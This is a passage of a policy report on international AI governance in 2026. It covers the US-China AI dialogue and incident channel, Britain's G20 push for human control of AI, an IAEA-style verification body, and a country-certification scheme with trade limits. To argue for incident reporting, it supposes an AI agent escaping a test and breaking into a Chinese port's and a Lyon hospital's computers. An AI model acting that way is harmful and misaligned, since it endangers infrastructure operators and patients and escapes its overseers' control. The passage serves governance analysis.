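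The White House and the Chinese government published separate accounts of the talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the wording was almost identical except for the name, which was "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American account and "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make relations more durable.

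According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on November 10 that the United States wanted to keep competing with China while the two countries exchanged methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them.

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese port's computers, Chinese officials might think the US government had attacked them. Washington could use the channel to explain quickly what had happened and help the port stop the agent, provided that the company told Washington and Beijing believed the message. The June 2026 order does not require companies to report incidents, so Washington might not know about the escape.

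EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that a week after Bessent spoke, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel also covers only the United States and China. If the same agent broke into a hospital in Lyon, European officials would get no warning under the agreement and would have to rely on the developer to report the incident, as the AI Act requires.

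Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xinhua reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) counts their dispute over AI chips and American export controls among the big differences that remain.

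The chip dispute limits how far the safety talks can go. Either country can report an accident without losing its position in the race, but letting the other side inspect models or data centres could reveal how far ahead or behind it is. Both would want something valuable in return for that access.

### Britain's plan for the G20 in 2027

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027. The group consists of 19 countries, including the US and China, plus the EU and the African Union. In a speech to the UN in September 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to put AI at the centre of the presidency and work towards common principles and standards (B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026)). He presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026)).

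On November 30 he told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree on the core principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls this urgent. A proposed "Manchester Compact" would add incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

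Governments should find it easy to agree that AI should remain under human control. Xi has said so, and Bessent has said much the same. The US–China channel is a partial precedent for incident reporting, and the White House accord is one for outside checks. Governments will find it harder to agree on who does the checks and who sees the results.

The G20 works by consensus, so either the US or China can weaken the text or block it. The Greek news site Enikos, drawing on Politico, also names domestic disagreements and a very tight timetable as obstacles (Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026)). Britain could settle for a deal among willing countries, but this would look much like the Paris Call.

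The British government under Burnham wants an international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, despite pressure in Parliament for stronger oversight at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). Waiting could prevent a clash between British rules and later global ones. But it weakens Britain's negotiating position, because a government is more convincing when it asks others to require independent checks if it already requires them itself. If the G20 talks fail, Britain will also have lost a year or more.

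### An international body that sets standards and verifies compliance

The Call for Control suggests an institution that would "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Supporters of such a body often compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

Verification could begin with computing power, since large training runs need a lot of equipment. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and a developer uses 40% of that capacity, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips running for about 96 days. Inspectors could compare a country's declared data centres with chip sales and electricity use, then visit the developer to confirm that it had run the agreed tests.

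Counting chips, like the AI Act's compute threshold, can miss a small model that is good at hacking or an ability that appears after training. The body would therefore also need testers.

The EU could contribute a good deal to an international body without changing its approach. The Commission already collects safety reports and can demand access to models on the EU market. The AI Act lets it share confidential information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement, so the international body would probably need a similar one. The EU could also use the body's standards in its Code of Practice. Covering military AI would require the consent of each EU country, because the Act leaves defence to them.

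The United States would have to change much more. Most leading developers are American, so inspectors would need access to companies on US soil, and an executive order could not give them a lasting right to that access. Congress would have to pass a law, and the Senate would normally have to approve any treaty. The government would also have to share some of its classified test results or accept a separate hacking test that foreigners could see. The Trump administration objects to the idea, which closely fits its definition of global governance.

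An international body could start without the US and test any model its members can access, but it could not verify what the leading companies do before release. The IAEA has a related weakness. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept its inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept only limited, voluntary ones. If an AI treaty exempted the leading powers in the same way, it would keep inspectors out of the countries with the most dangerous models.

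### Certifying countries and limiting trade with the rest

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a different design. An International AI Organization would certify countries, leaving each government to supervise its own companies. It would work in four steps:

1. The organisation agrees minimum standards for how a country regulates civilian AI.
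2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and enforces them.
3. The organisation audits the country's rules and regulators, and certifies the country if they are good enough.
4. Members ban imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and may refuse to sell those countries AI chips and other inputs.

Trager and colleagues draw on aviation, among other fields. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how countries oversee their airlines, and the US restricts flights by airlines from countries whose oversight it finds inadequate. The EU also bans unsafe foreign airlines. The US and the EU therefore already make market access depend partly on how well another country regulates.

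The plan has two advantages over international inspectors. Companies would reveal their secrets only to their own government, and countries would have an economic reason to join. That incentive depends on who else is a member. In the two-country game used earlier, a country gains 5 by skipping safety tests if the lead is worth 20, and 25 if the lead is worth 40. Suppose the country also earns 60 from selling AI goods abroad. If members buy 20% of those exports, it would lose 12 if excluded, which is enough to deter it from skipping tests when the lead is worth 20. To deter it when the lead is worth 40, members would have to buy more than 25/60 of its exports, or about 42%.

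Import bans would be hard to apply to products made with the help of AI. An engineer in an uncertified country might use a local model to design one part of a German car, and customs officers would have no way to tell. A ban on the models themselves would be simpler, though users could still download open-weight models. Poor countries might also lose access to AI because they cannot afford a regulator, so the organisation would have to help them set one up.

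The EU would need a new law to assess countries, because the AI Act regulates companies and their models. It has already decided which countries protect Europeans' data well enough to receive it. The EU would also have to defend the bans under trade law as a safety measure applied equally to everyone.

The greater difficulty is that the US would probably fail the audit today. Its main federal scheme is voluntary, and state laws cover only part of the country. If the EU adopted the trade limits first, it would have to bar American models that its own businesses depend on or exempt the largest producer. Trump threatened tariffs over a single fine on Google, so a ban would probably provoke much harsher retaliation. The US would first need to pass a federal law that makes testing and incident reporting compulsory and gives an agency the power to enforce both.

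Washington would also have to reconsider the purpose of its controls on advanced AI chips, which now restrict sales to China mainly to protect American security and preserve the US lead. Under certification, China could regain access by meeting the safety standards. This would give Beijing a strong reason to join, but Washington would have to allow its main rival to buy the chips if China passed a safety audit.
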